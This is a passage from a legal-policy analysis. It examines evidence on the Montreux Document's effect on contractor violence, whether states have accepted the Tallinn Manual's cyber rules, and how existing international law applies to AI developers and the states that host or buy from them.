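Petersohn concludes that contractors were on average not excessively violent. But dividing his casualty figures by the number of people per incident shows that contractors had about three times as many friendly-fire casualties per head as US troops, though fewer than Iraqi troops. Friendly-fire figures also don't show how often guards shoot at civilian cars. Petersohn reports 0.18 casualties per incident for more professional companies and 0.52 for less professional ones, but warns that the data have gaps. None of these figures is a comparison of the same companies before and after 2008.

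### The claim that joining cuts violence by 72%

DCAF's *Joining the Montreux Document reduces the incidence of violence against civilians* (2022) makes the boldest claim about the document's effects in its title. The claim rests on an article by Penel and Petersohn, which DCAF quotes as finding that the rate of violence against civilians fell by 72% where governments involved in the Montreux process hired contractors. Petersohn repeated the figure in 2023. Penel and Petersohn's article is the only broad statistical test, but it does not show that joining has any effect.

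Penel and Petersohn combined their own record of who hired private fighters, whether companies or mercenaries, with the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's count of civilians whom governments or organised groups deliberately killed. Their record covers African, Asian, Latin American and Middle Eastern countries that had a civil war at some point between 1980 and 2016. The Uppsala count starts in 1989 and includes only cases with at least 25 deaths in a year. Each observation is one country in one year, and most of the models use 1,224 observations.

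They analysed the deaths with negative binomial regression, a method for counts that are mostly low but sometimes very high. If the other variables stay the same, a one-unit increase in a variable with coefficient *b* multiplies the expected number of deaths by exp(*b*), a change of (exp(*b*) − 1) × 100 percent. The models also control for civil war, the relative strength of rebels, regime type, political instability and natural resources.

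Two variables in the same model test whether supporters of the Document behave better. The first marks countries and years in which one of the 17 original signatories was hiring contractors, and its coefficient is +0.90. The second marks the same states only after 2005, and its coefficient is −1.31. Before 2005, the expected number of killings where these states hired contractors was therefore exp(0.90) = 2.46 times the number elsewhere. After 2005, the two coefficients add up to −0.41. Since exp(−0.41) = 0.66, the expected number was about a third lower than elsewhere.

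The 72% comes from the second coefficient alone, since exp(−1.31) = 0.27. It compares the original signatories with their own much worse record before 2005. Readers of DCAF's headline will probably think it compares states that joined with states that did not, but the model's estimate for that comparison is 34%. Penel and Petersohn do not report a standard error for the sum of the two coefficients, so it is unclear whether the 34% is statistically significant.

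Several other percentages in the accepted manuscript do not follow from its coefficients either.

| Comparison | Coefficient | Change this implies | Change given in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebels hire contractors | +0.51 | 67% more killings | 66% more |
| Original signatories hire, after 2005 compared with before | −1.31 | 73% fewer | 72% fewer |
| Original signatories hire, after 2005, compared with all other cases | −0.41 | 34% fewer | none |
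| Companies are present | −0.81 | 56% fewer | 44% fewer |
| Mercenaries are present | −0.94 | 61% fewer | 39% fewer |
| All companies present come from democracies, compared with none | −0.41 | 34% fewer | 66% fewer |

In the last three rows, the manuscript seems to give the percentage of killings that remained as the percentage decrease. A footnote also gives 13% as the result of adding the two Montreux coefficients, which doesn't match anything in the text. Anyone quoting these figures should check them against the published article.

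Even if the 72% figure is correct, it does not show that the Document caused the fall. Penel and Petersohn count the future signatories as members from 2005, three years before governments adopted the text, because, they argue, these states were already committed to the norms when discussions started. If so, the commitment came before the text. Their data end in 2011, so they cover only three full years after adoption. The data also predate ICoCA, PSC.1 and the contract terms that depend on them, so the study cannot test the most plausible way the Document could have influenced companies.

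The variable covers only the original 17 states, although 61 have now joined. Penel and Petersohn chose it to indicate how satisfied a government is with the existing international order, on the theory that satisfied states have more to lose by breaking its rules. The variable therefore tests whether certain kinds of state behave better, not whether signing changes their behaviour. Petersohn writes that voluntary frameworks bring together actors who already agree, or can be persuaded, that the norms are valuable. Penel and Petersohn conclude that regulation may not be a promising way to stop the trade in atrocities, and they suggest prosecutions at the International Criminal Court instead. DCAF's article omits this conclusion.

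Peace in Angola and Sierra Leone, two of the 17 original signatories, may account for part of the fall. Both countries hired the South African company Executive Outcomes in the 1990s, during civil wars in which armed groups killed large numbers of civilians, and both wars ended in 2002. The model records whether a country had a civil war, but not how brutal it was. It also has no separate variable for the years after 2005 in all the other countries. The 1990s included the Rwandan genocide and the massacres in eastern Congo, and a general decline in such killings since then would make the signatories' improvement look larger than it was.

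The result for mercenaries is the strongest evidence against DCAF's reading. Mercenaries had no licence, industry code or corporate client checking their certificates, yet the fall in killings where they were present was about as large as for companies. Penel and Petersohn suggest that mercenaries also care about their reputation, because they come from the same pool of workers and want to be hired again. Alternatively, clients may tend to use both mercenaries and companies in places where mass killing is less likely for other reasons. The researchers tried to rule out reverse causation by comparing killings with the previous year's contracts, and most results held up. But this check does not rule out lasting differences between places that the model does not measure.

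The study's outcome measure is also a poor match for the Document's purpose. The Uppsala figures count deliberate killings by governments and organised groups across the whole country, rather than killings by contractors in particular. The 17 deaths at Nisour Square would fall below the threshold of 25. The study therefore tests whether hiring contractors is associated with mass killing, whereas most of the Document's good practices deal with guards who shoot carelessly, arrive untrained or escape prosecution.

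The Montreux Document takes no position on legitimacy and leaves each state to decide which services to contract out. DCAF misreads it in saying that states that join agree on which services companies may legitimately provide, and Penel and Petersohn make a similar claim about the original signatories. The text therefore doesn't contain the agreement that is supposed to explain the 72%.

One result in the study favours regulation. Killings were lower where more of the companies present had their headquarters in democracies, which Penel and Petersohn use as a proxy for home states with high human rights standards. National law could explain this, but companies from democracies may simply work in safer places and for better clients. Hiring by governments in general had no statistically significant association with killings.

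### Did it take the place of a treaty?

Critics worry that restatements make a treaty seem unnecessary. In 2010, two years after Montreux, the UN working group on mercenaries sent the UN Human Rights Council its draft convention, which would have reserved certain tasks for states and set up a complaints committee. The Council did not adopt the draft, and instead set up an intergovernmental group to consider whether to write rules at all.

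Thirty-two states voted for the UN Human Rights Council's working group, and 12, including the United States and Britain, voted against. The Council's *Open-ended intergovernmental working group* lists Switzerland, Norway and the Maldives as abstaining. Jordan, Qatar, Uganda and Uruguay had joined the Montreux Document the year before and still voted in favour, so supporting a restatement did not stop them from wanting more. Russia, which had not joined Montreux, also voted in favour.

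The first group made little progress, and in 2017 the Council created a new one to work on the content of an international framework. Its mandate is to do this "without prejudging the nature thereof" (UN Human Rights Council, 2022), so the outcome could be a treaty or another non-binding text. The group had a first full draft in 2022. ICoCA (2025) reports that the group worked from a revised fourth draft at its sixth session, in April 2025, and that the association took part.

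A fifth draft followed, which Mosidze (2025) criticises in *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law* for doing too little about the risk that these companies spread weapons. In *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies*, Privacy International proposes adding the right to privacy throughout the revised version because companies increasingly use surveillance technology. Governments were still discussing a draft on 27 April 2026, sixteen years after the first proposal, when Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, addressed the group and called for an effective international framework (statement reposted in Isenberg, 2026, *High Commissioner Türk*).

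The Montreux Document probably did not cause most of this delay. The United States and Britain, where most of the internationally active companies are based, opposed even the 2010 group, and neither had joined the UN Mercenary Convention of 1989. Without Montreux, the most likely outcome was no agreed text, or a treaty that the companies' main clients had not joined. The Document did make opposition easier to defend, because governments could say that the law was already clear and that they were applying it, but nobody has shown that this argument changed any votes.

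Unlike Montreux, the UN draft could require states to make companies liable and to compensate victims, but it would bind only the states that ratified it. Russia's vote in 2010 did not commit it to anything, and in the following years it relied on Wagner while denying any connection. Such a state can decline to ratify a treaty, or ratify it and keep denying that the fighters are its own.

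## Have states accepted the Tallinn Manual's rules?

A government can join the Montreux Document by sending a letter, but no government can sign the Tallinn Manual. The evidence of whether states accept its rules is therefore indirect, and comes from what governments say when someone hacks them and what they publish about the law. That evidence was thin in 2018, but there is far more of it now. It shows wide support for the Manual's rule on sovereignty, which Britain openly rejects, and a lasting split over due diligence.

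### Eleven incidents

*A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (Efrony and Shany, 2018) was the first detailed test of whether states had accepted the Manual's rules. It covers eleven cyber operations that took place after the first manual appeared in 2013. For each one, Efrony and Shany examined whether the states involved referred to their legal rights and duties as the Manual describes them, and whether the states' conduct matched the rules.

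"A Rule Book on the Shelf?" (Efrony and Shany, 2018) found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the Manual's rules. It also found that states differed in how much they wanted legal certainty in cyberspace, and that the growing need to respond jointly to cyberattacks might lead them to view the rules more favourably.

Two of the eleven cases show why the first finding was so cautious.

**Sony Pictures, 2014.** In November 2014 hackers broke into Sony Pictures' network, wiped thousands of its computers, and published private emails and unreleased films. They later threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about killing the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. On 19 December the FBI named the North Korean government as the attacker. President Obama promised a proportionate response, and two days later he called the attack "cyber-vandalism", a term with no meaning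 in international law. In January 2015 he imposed sanctions on ten North Korean individuals and three organisations.

North Korea denied the attack and proposed a joint investigation, while praising the hackers as sympathisers who had done a righteous deed. It did not argue that a state may lawfully carry out such an attack. Under the Manual, the United States could plausibly have claimed that North Korea had violated its sovereignty by causing damage on US territory, and that it was entitled to take countermeasures. It made neither claim, and it did not need to, because a state may usually impose sanctions of this kind as retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act that requires no earlier breach by the other side.

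Hackers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party, and WikiLeaks began publishing them in July 2016, days before the party's convention. In October the US government publicly blamed Russia's leadership. On 29 December President Obama expelled 35 Russian officials, closed two Russian compounds and imposed sanctions on Russia's intelligence services. He accused Russia of violating "established international norms of behavior", which could mean international law or non-binding norms.

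Russia denied involvement. In June 2017 President Putin suggested that patriotic private hackers might have acted on their own, which is an argument about facts and attribution. Weeks before the expulsions, the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, had said in a speech that a state would clearly breach the ban on intervention if it interfered with another country's ability to hold an election or manipulated the results. The US government did not apply that test to the theft and publication of genuine emails. As with Sony, it chose responses that were lawful whether or not Russia had breached the ban.

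Governments responded in much the same way to the two most damaging attacks of 2017, the WannaCry ransomware, which hit British hospitals, and NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide from Ukraine. Britain, the United States and others blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, and both accused countries denied responsibility. In its February 2018 statement on NotPetya, Britain accused Russia of disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty but did not say whether that disregard was unlawful. Three months later, Britain's attorney general implied in a speech that it was not unlawful in itself.

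### What silence can show

In these cases, a victim may have kept quiet for reasons other than rejecting the Manual. It may not want to reveal how it traced the attacker, it may want to keep its choice of responses open, or its own agencies may do similar things. Many operations also remain secret from the states they affect. Silence counts as acceptance only where states were able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction, and in most cyber incidents at least one of those conditions is doubtful.

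The denials are just as hard to interpret. Denials normally help to confirm a rule, but governments also deny spying, which international law does not generally forbid, so a government may deny a hack only out of embarrassment. The victims didn't cite the Manual, but that matters little because governments seldom quote scholars when they protest.

States mostly stayed silent in the years when their practice could have confirmed the Manual's rules. That silence counts against any claim that the second manual's more contestable rules rested on an established pattern of states asserting them.

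Boer points out a flaw in Efrony and Shany's study, which left out operations from before 2013 because states could not have followed a book that did not yet exist. If the Manual only restates older law, earlier incidents would test its rules equally well, and they would also have provided a comparison. Iran, for instance, brought no formal legal claim over Stuxnet, which predates the first manual. Victims were reluctant to make legal accusations both before and after the book appeared, so their reluctance is weak evidence about its influence.

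### Governments put their views on paper

Soon after the study, more states began to publish national positions, which are statements of how a government thinks international law applies to a subject. Such statements were rare before 2019. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, a chapter for the UN's disarmament research institute, count 23 states with positions on cyberspace in December 2021. Twelve more followed by July 2025, and then Belgium and Slovenia, for a total of 37.

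The African Union's Peace and Security Council adopted a common position in January 2024, and the EU adopted its own in a declaration that November. The EU (2026) told a UN meeting in July that over 100 states had published positions, individually or collectively.

By Gronke and Steinbrecher's list, about 66 of the 100 or so states have spoken only through a regional text. These are all of the African Union's 55 members except Kenya, and 12 of the 27 EU members. Such a text is still evidence of what its members believe, but it is a compromise and shows less about any single government. The African Union (2024) presents its position as a non-exhaustive contribution that may evolve, and encourages its members to issue their own statements.

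NATO's members are the best documented. According to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a report on a 2026 paper by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, 17 of the 32 allies have published individual positions and ten more are covered only by the EU declaration. The other five, Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey, have published nothing. Albania has not set out its view of the law even though it broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in 2022 over a cyberattack on its government systems.

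There seems to be no published count of how often these positions cite or follow the Manual. Kasper and Veersalu compare the allies' positions with one another. Individual texts show that governments have read the Manual closely but do not treat it as binding. In 2019, the Netherlands cited and broadly endorsed Rule 4, on sovereignty. In 2021, Germany explicitly agreed with the Manual on several points. In 2019, France expressly rejected the Manual's view that a cyber operation counts as an attack in wartime only if it causes injury or physical damage.

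States have accepted the Manual's test for a use of force more readily than its other rules. All allied states that have taken a position compare an operation's effects with those of conventional force, as Rule 69 does. Many would also consider severe economic harm, on which the Manual's experts could not agree. The United States treats any use of force as an armed attack that permits self-defence, whereas the Manual and most allies reserve that right for the gravest cases.

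### Three decades of talks at the United Nations

Russia first raised information security at the UN General Assembly in 1998. From 2004 the UN discussed it in small groups of government experts. In 2013 one of these groups agreed that international law, in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do in cyberspace, and in 2015 another listed the main principles. A 2017 group failed to agree on a report, partly because its members disagreed about how the law applies.

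The UN then ran two bodies at the same time, a sixth expert group and an open-ended working group that every member state could join. Russia had initiated the working group as a counterweight to the expert groups, which it and others considered dominated by the West. Both bodies reported in 2021. A new open-ended group met from 2021 to July 2025. A permanent body called the Global Mechanism has replaced it and held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026.

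These talks have produced little agreement on how any particular rule applies. Gronke and Steinbrecher report that delegations argued at length about humanitarian law, self-defence and state responsibility, and that the 2025 final report merely notes differing views on several of the hardest topics. Cuba, China and Russia objected that applying the law of war to cyberspace would help militarise it. Several states replied that rules limiting harm to civilians do not legitimise war.

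States disagree about whether to restate existing law or negotiate a new treaty. A large group maintains that existing law is enough and that states only lack a shared understanding of it. Digital Watch names Cuba, China, Pakistan and Russia as wanting new legal instruments to fill gaps. Russia and its co-sponsors have submitted an outline of a UN convention. No NATO member calls for a convention in its position. Brazil, the Philippines and Egypt see the two approaches as compatible, since agreement on existing rules could lead to new ones.

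The Tallinn Manual has not ended the demand for a treaty. The states that most want a treaty also doubt that existing law applies automatically, so their position is consistent. It also serves their interests, because until a treaty exists they can contest how far they are bound.

### Sovereignty: a rule that spread and a government that refused it

Rule 4 of the second Tallinn Manual forbids a state to violate another's sovereignty by cyber means, even without force or coercion. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, rejected this rule in May 2018. He accepted that sovereignty is fundamental to the international order, but said that a specific ban on cyber operations, beyond the existing ban on intervention, could not be derived from it. He was answering people who had sought to establish such a rule, and he clearly had the Manual in mind.

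His speech prompted other states to state their positions. France, the Netherlands, Germany, Austria, Finland, Italy, Norway, Sweden and Iran all published positions that treat sovereignty as a rule a state can break. At the UN, Brazil, Singapore, Japan, South Africa, Thailand and Vietnam supported the same view. The US view was closer to Britain's. In 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel said there was not enough consistent practice to show that custom generally prohibits such operations, though a US statement the next year said that some of them could be unlawful. Israel urged delegations not to use UN reports to settle the question.

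| Position | Is sovereignty a rule that cyber operations can breach? | Is due diligence a binding duty in cyberspace? |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) | Yes, but the experts disagreed on the limits | Yes |
| Netherlands (2019) | Yes, and broadly endorses Rule 4 | Yes |
| France (2019) | Yes, and sets a low threshold | Yes |
| New Zealand (2020) | Yes, but the limits need more practice | Not yet convinced |
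| United States (2020, 2021) | Doubtful as a general rule | No general duty identified |
| Britain (2018, 2021) | No | Not yet |
| African Union (2024) | Yes, with no minimum level of harm | Yes |

States that endorse Rule 4, on sovereignty, agree less than their number suggests. Most NATO allies would see a breach where an operation causes substantial harm in another country, but not where its effects are negligible. The African Union is stricter and treats any unauthorised access by a state to infrastructure in another state's territory as unlawful, which would make a good deal of ordinary spying illegal. China and Iran champion sovereignty partly because it supports their claim, made long before the Manual, to control what their citizens see online. Several governments that endorse Rule 4 would strongly dispute that claim.

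States have also invoked these rules less often in response to actual cyber operations than in their declarations. Georgia is one of the few victims to have done so, saying in February 2020 that a Russian attack on its websites and broadcasters had infringed its sovereignty. By contrast, no government is known to have protested in 2019 when French police took over a server in France that controlled a network of infected computers and used it to delete the malware from about 850,000 machines, most of them in Latin America. Weeks later, France published a position under which foreign states can breach its sovereignty merely by producing effects on French territory by digital means.

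France may consider harmless clean-up lawful, or it may not have considered how the rule applies to its own operations. The Latin American governments' silence does not settle the question, because few governments would complain about a free repair.

Gronke and Steinbrecher report that all UN members could accept the wording that sovereignty "and the international norms and principles that flow from sovereignty" apply to states' cyber activities. Britain can read this as binding states only to specific prohibitions, and France can read it as making sovereignty itself a binding rule. As with some of the looser statements in the Montreux Document, states agreed to the wording without agreeing on what it means.

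Britain has tried to show that its view leaves no dangerous gap. In 2022 its attorney general, Suella Braverman, argued that the ban on coercive intervention already covers serious disruption of energy supplies, medical care, the economy and elections. If other governments accept so broad a reading, the two camps would condemn most of the same attacks, though for different reasons. They would still disagree about quieter operations, such as entering a foreign network to alter or delete a few files. British and American agencies probably have most reason to keep those operations lawful.

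A persistent objector must object while a rule is still forming, so it also matters when Rule 4 became law. The Manual presents the rule as already law in June 2016. If that is right, Britain's objection in 2018 came too late and the rule binds it. If the rule took shape only as governments endorsed it from 2019 onwards, Britain objected in time, but the Manual was not a correct restatement when it appeared. Governments that cite Rule 4 against Britain have to rely on the first account, but the evidence for the second is better.

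The Manual therefore gave many governments wording that they now present as law, which is a real step towards making it binding. It also prompted Britain to deny the rule clearly and publicly, which Britain might never have done if nobody had written the rule down.

### Due diligence: two texts that disagree

The Manual's Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence to prevent anyone from using its territory for seriously harmful operations against other states. ComplexDiscovery reports that most NATO members regard this duty as binding, while Britain and the United States conclude that it is not yet binding in cyberspace. Gronke and Steinbrecher found no consensus at the UN on whether the duty is binding or what it would require.

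The objectors generally do not dispute the Corfu Channel judgment, but they deny that states have accepted a version of it for cyberspace. Britain argued in 2021 that there was too little state practice to support a rule, since states had called the cyberspace version a non-binding norm. Israel's deputy attorney general made a similar point in 2020, saying that states did cooperate against hackers on each other's territory, but voluntarily.

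The UN's experts had written the norm in 2015, two years before the second manual. Governments that wanted to deny the duty could therefore cite a text, agreed by states, that listed the same idea as a voluntary standard. Supporters of the duty reply that a voluntary norm can exist alongside a legal duty with the same content, and the UN reports themselves state that the norms do not alter existing law. This is correct, but it shows only that the norm is compatible with a duty. Evidence that states believe they have such a duty is still missing.

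State practice offers some support for the duty but does not quite prove it. In July 2021, after criminal gangs in Russia had attacked an American fuel pipeline and a large meat processor, President Biden said he had told Putin that the United States expected Russia to act against such gangs if given enough information, even though the state did not sponsor them. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of one of the gangs and said it had done so at America's request.

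Biden's demand had almost every element of Rule 7, which requires a state that knows of a harmful operation to take feasible measures against it. But a few months earlier his government had written that it could not find the state practice and legal belief needed to establish a general duty of due diligence, so under the test for custom the demand is conduct without *opinio juris*.

States are cautious partly because a binding duty exposes them to claims, and possibly countermeasures, whenever criminals operate from their networks. Thailand and Egypt addressed this at the UN by tying the duty to each state's capabilities. That fits the older law, which never required the same effort of every state, and it probably makes the duty easier for poorer countries to accept. It does less to reassure the United States and Britain, which have large networks, plenty of capacity and many potential claimants.

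### Would states have reached these views anyway?

States probably would have accepted the most basic points without the Tallinn Manual, since the ICJ had already held that the UN Charter covers all weapons. In September 2012, before the first manual was published, the US State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, said that international law applies in cyberspace and that a cyber operation can be a use of force if its effects resemble those of a bomb. The UN experts agreed that the Charter applies in June 2013, a few months after the manual appeared. Members of the Tallinn group also advised governments, so the group and governments influenced each other.

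The UN is the more likely cause of the surge in written positions. Twelve states published their first position in 2021, more than in any other year, and most of them did so in a compendium that the UN expert group arranged. Efrony and Shany's third finding therefore needs adjusting. They expected joint responses to attacks to bring states closer to the Manual. Joint accusations did become more common, but they rarely name a rule, and states converged mainly in documents written for diplomatic meetings.

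The case for the Manual's influence is strongest on sovereignty. Governments had long invoked the principle, but before the Manual hardly any had presented it as a free-standing prohibition on cyber operations below the level of coercion. Afterwards many did, some in the Manual's own words, and Britain framed its dissent as a response to the same proposition. Political interest explains why China or Iran would favour a strict rule, but not why the Dutch and the Germans adopted that particular formula. This evidence fits well with Ingber's argument in *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace* that the Tallinn projects themselves compelled states to develop legal positions.

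The CCDCOE, the centre behind the Manual, has also helped governments draft their national positions. Its *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities* (2025) was launched alongside the last session of the UN working group. Kasper, who heads the centre's law branch, said in a briefing for the Council of Europe that many states had been interested but lacked a clear method. Governments still reach their own conclusions, but this help makes officials more likely to start from the Manual's questions.

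The centre began work on a third edition in 2021, again under Michael Schmitt. It asked experts around the world to suggest how the rules and commentary should change "in the light of emerging State practice". Schmitt said in an announcement on the University of Reading's website that the manual was being revised because states are now taking positions on how the law governs cyber activities. The third edition does not appear to have come out by December 2026, so the second remains current.

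The third edition of the Tallinn Manual will be able to draw on several dozen governments' statements of what they think the law is, which the earlier editions could not. Some of those governments took their wording from the second edition. Their statements still count towards customary law, because a state's belief that a rule binds it counts wherever the belief came from. But the third edition cannot use them to prove that the second was right in 2017. It will also have to explain why the sovereignty rule, which the experts called settled, still divides NATO, whose cyber defence centre sponsored the manual.

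## What existing international law already applies to AI developers and the states around them?

Governments argued for years about how existing international law applies to cyberspace, but they accepted fairly quickly that it covers military AI. In 2024 the UN General Assembly recognised that international law applies to a military AI system at every stage, from research to review after use. Antonio Coco, a law lecturer at Essex, calls this the prevailing consensus among states in the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025). The reasoning is that the rules do not depend on the tool, so the ban on targeting hospitals also covers targeting by software.

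That consensus is about armies, and it involves AI developers only as suppliers. Coco reports that a group of government experts has been drafting rules on autonomous weapons, and that its May 2025 text recognises duties under humanitarian law for states, parties to a conflict and individuals, but not for machines. The text does not list companies among those with duties. As with security contractors, most of the law applies to developers through the states around them.

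### Armies that buy models

An army that buys an AI model must use it lawfully, like any other equipment. The main basis for a claim on the developer's home state is the duty under the Geneva Conventions to ensure respect for the Conventions. The United States, home to several of the leading developers, interprets this duty narrowly.

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own rules. *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (Yang 2025) describes the review as a duty of conduct that leaves states some discretion. It lists as unsettled whether a review must cover later versions as well as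 the prototype, whether it must extend to the software and even the training data, and whether a weapon fails if it complies with humanitarian law but breaches some other rule.

These points matter more for a general-purpose model than for a missile, because a developer may replace its model several times a year, and the same model can draft letters in one office and rank targets in another. A model that summarises reports is probably not a means of warfare. Once an army connects it to target selection, the combined system probably is, and the army has to review it. To do that properly, the army needs to know how the developer trained and tested the model. International law does not oblige the developer to disclose this, so the army has to secure the information in the contract.

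The Tallinn Manual's Rule 110 requires a similar review of cyber weapons. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) applies that rule to autonomous systems only by analogy, because the Manual's experts did not have fully autonomous targeting in mind.

The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty forbids states from transferring weapons that they know would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, and requires a risk assessment for other exports. Yang notes that it is unclear whether AI software counts as one of the "parts and components" that the treaty covers, and that any reading has to allow for the software's peaceful uses. The United States signed the treaty but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify it.

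### When data centres and staff lose protection

Humanitarian law also governs when an enemy may attack a technology company. On 2 March 2026 Iranian drones struck data centres belonging to an American company in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strikes caused outages at banks and payment platforms across the Gulf. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the sites supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Three days later, American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran.

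An object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If the US military ran intelligence analysis on those servers, as Iran claimed, the buildings that housed them could have qualified, but not the company as a whole, because the test applies to specific objects. Iran would still have had to weigh the expected harm to civilians, including people who depended on the same servers. If a data centre is in a country that is not at war with the attacker, the attacker also needs a legal basis for using force there.

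Hickey and colleagues point out that cloud companies often use software to separate military from civilian data but process both on the same machines. AI probably makes this harder to fix, because a developer that serves a defence ministry and the public from one pool of chips cannot easily show which racks are civilian at a given moment.

The default for employees is that they are civilians whom nobody may attack, as Jonathan Horowitz, a legal adviser at the ICRC, stresses in Just Security. They lose that protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's test has three conditions:

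- The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
- It must cause that harm directly, in one causal step, or form an integral part of a concrete military operation that does.
- Its specific purpose must be to support one side at the other's expense.

An engineer who trains a general model at head office fails the second condition, that the harm must follow in one causal step. Someone who adjusts a targeting system for a unit in the middle of an operation might meet all three conditions. Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive adversary could make the same argument about anyone who refines models that identify targets. The ICRC's reading would not support that argument, because general improvements are several steps from any particular strike, but some governments reject the one-step condition as too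 narrow.

These rules impose duties only on the attacker and on the state that mixed its military work with civilian services. A company does not break international law when its data centre becomes a military objective.

### Human rights

Human rights treaties bind states, which must also protect people from harm by private companies. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said a state must ensure that the activities of companies based on its territory respect the right to life of people in other countries, if the effect on those people is direct and reasonably foreseeable. The committee's comments are authoritative but not binding, and the United States maintains that the covenant does not apply outside its territory.

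A government that uses a model to police a city or decide on benefits keeps all its human rights obligations, just as it does when it hires guards for a prison. States must also regulate private use of models, but have wide discretion over how. The UN Guiding Principles add only a social expectation for the companies themselves to respect human rights.

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, is the first binding treaty on the subject. It obliges its parties to address the risks that private companies' AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but lets them choose how. It excludes national defence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) points out that the drafters deliberately kept the convention's principles general. The convention does not specifically address the danger that AI could threaten human survival.

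### Harm that crosses a border

The duty established in Trail Smelter and Corfu Channel applies to whatever a state allows on its territory, so in principle it covers an AI laboratory. Under the current standard, from the ICJ's climate opinion of July 2025, states must "employ all means reasonably available to them" to prevent environmental harm as far as possible, as quoted in a University of Auckland paper. The Court made the standard "stringent" for climate change.

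How far existing law helps depends on the harm. If an AI system running a chemical plant near a border lets a toxic cloud escape, the case is much like Trail Smelter, and it doesn't matter that software made the mistake. If a developer's system breaks into a hospital's computers in another country, the nearest rule is the due diligence duty in cyberspace, which most NATO members accept but Britain and the United States do not.

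A model that helps a stranger abroad do damage is much further from the old cases. The smelter's fumes rose from Canadian soil and the mines lay in Albanian water, but here someone the developer has never met freely chooses to do harm in another country. In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted draft articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities, which require prior authorisation and a risk assessment. They cover only harm that an activity causes "through its physical consequences". Training a model has physical consequences, mostly heat and electricity demand, but these are not what concerns people abroad. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* finds no direct tie between the climate opinion and cyber operations, but predicts that some states will borrow the Court's reasoning, mainly to protect the environment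 in military activities.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The firmest law concerns weapons of mass destruction. Nearly every state has joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which requires them to prohibit and prevent the development or acquisition of biological weapons on their territory, and not to help any state make them. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and forbids parties to assist "anyone", in any way. Parties must also make the prohibited acts a crime for people and companies, so the treaty applies to them indirectly, as the bribery convention does.

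Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 binds every UN member, including those outside these conventions. It has three main parts:

1. States must not support non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
2. They must pass and enforce laws that prohibit such attempts, including helping with them or financing them.
3. They must set up controls, including export controls, over "related materials".

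A developer that knowingly helped a terrorist group make a pathogen would commit a crime under any national law that complies with Resolution 1540. Most of the worry about AI concerns a developer that has no such intention but supplies a model that happens to be good at biology. Only the third part of the resolution, which requires states to control related materials, could apply to that developer. The resolution defines related materials as materials, equipment and technology covered by multilateral arrangements or national control lists, so a model falls under this obligation only if one of them covers it.

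In January 2025 the United States added the weights of the most advanced closed models, the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run it, to its export control list. The rule exempted weights that a developer had already published. In May the government announced that it would withdraw the rule. The United States complied with Resolution 1540 with or without the rule, because the resolution requires effective controls but leaves the contents of the list largely to each government.

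### When helping is a crime

Company staff can be criminally liable for assisting war crimes, crimes against humanity or genocide. The Bruno Tesch case is the classic example. In a more recent case about dual-use goods, a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat in 2005 of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government a chemical used to make mustard gas. The chemical also has innocent uses, such as in the textile industry, but he knew what Iraq wanted it for.

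The state of mind required to convict someone of assisting a crime depends on the court. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda convicted people who knew that their help contributed substantially to a crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires that the person acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and an executive who only wanted the sale could deny having that purpose. However, knowledge can be enough under the statute's provision on contributions to a group's crimes. The Court cannot try companies, and the United States and China are not members.

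Under the older test, an executive who keeps selling targeting software to an army after learning that the army uses it to attack civilians runs a real risk of criminal liability. A researcher who publishes a model does not run that risk, even if she is sure someone will misuse it, because she knows of no particular crime.

Commanders and managers are liable for failing to control subordinates who commit crimes, but an autonomous machine is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a system acting at machine speed may give a commander no warning before the harm occurs. Yang points out that war crimes require intent, or at least acceptance of a likely result, and that the machine's independence may make it hard to tell what the operator knew.

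### One developer, two models

The Montreux categories show how far these bodies of law fit together. Suppose a developer in state A sells a model to the armed forces of state B, which use it to choose targets in their war against state C. The developer also publishes the weights of a second model online. A criminal group in state D downloads them and uses the model to attack hospital computers in other countries.

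| State | The model sold to B | The model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| A (Home State) | Must not knowingly help B to break the law. Must do what it can to ensure respect for humanitarian law, though some governments deny this duty. | Must prohibit help with weapons of mass destruction. Can set conditions before release, but no clear rule obliges it to. |
| B (Contracting State) | Must review the system, use it lawfully and answer for its soldiers' strikes. | Only the duties that every state has. |
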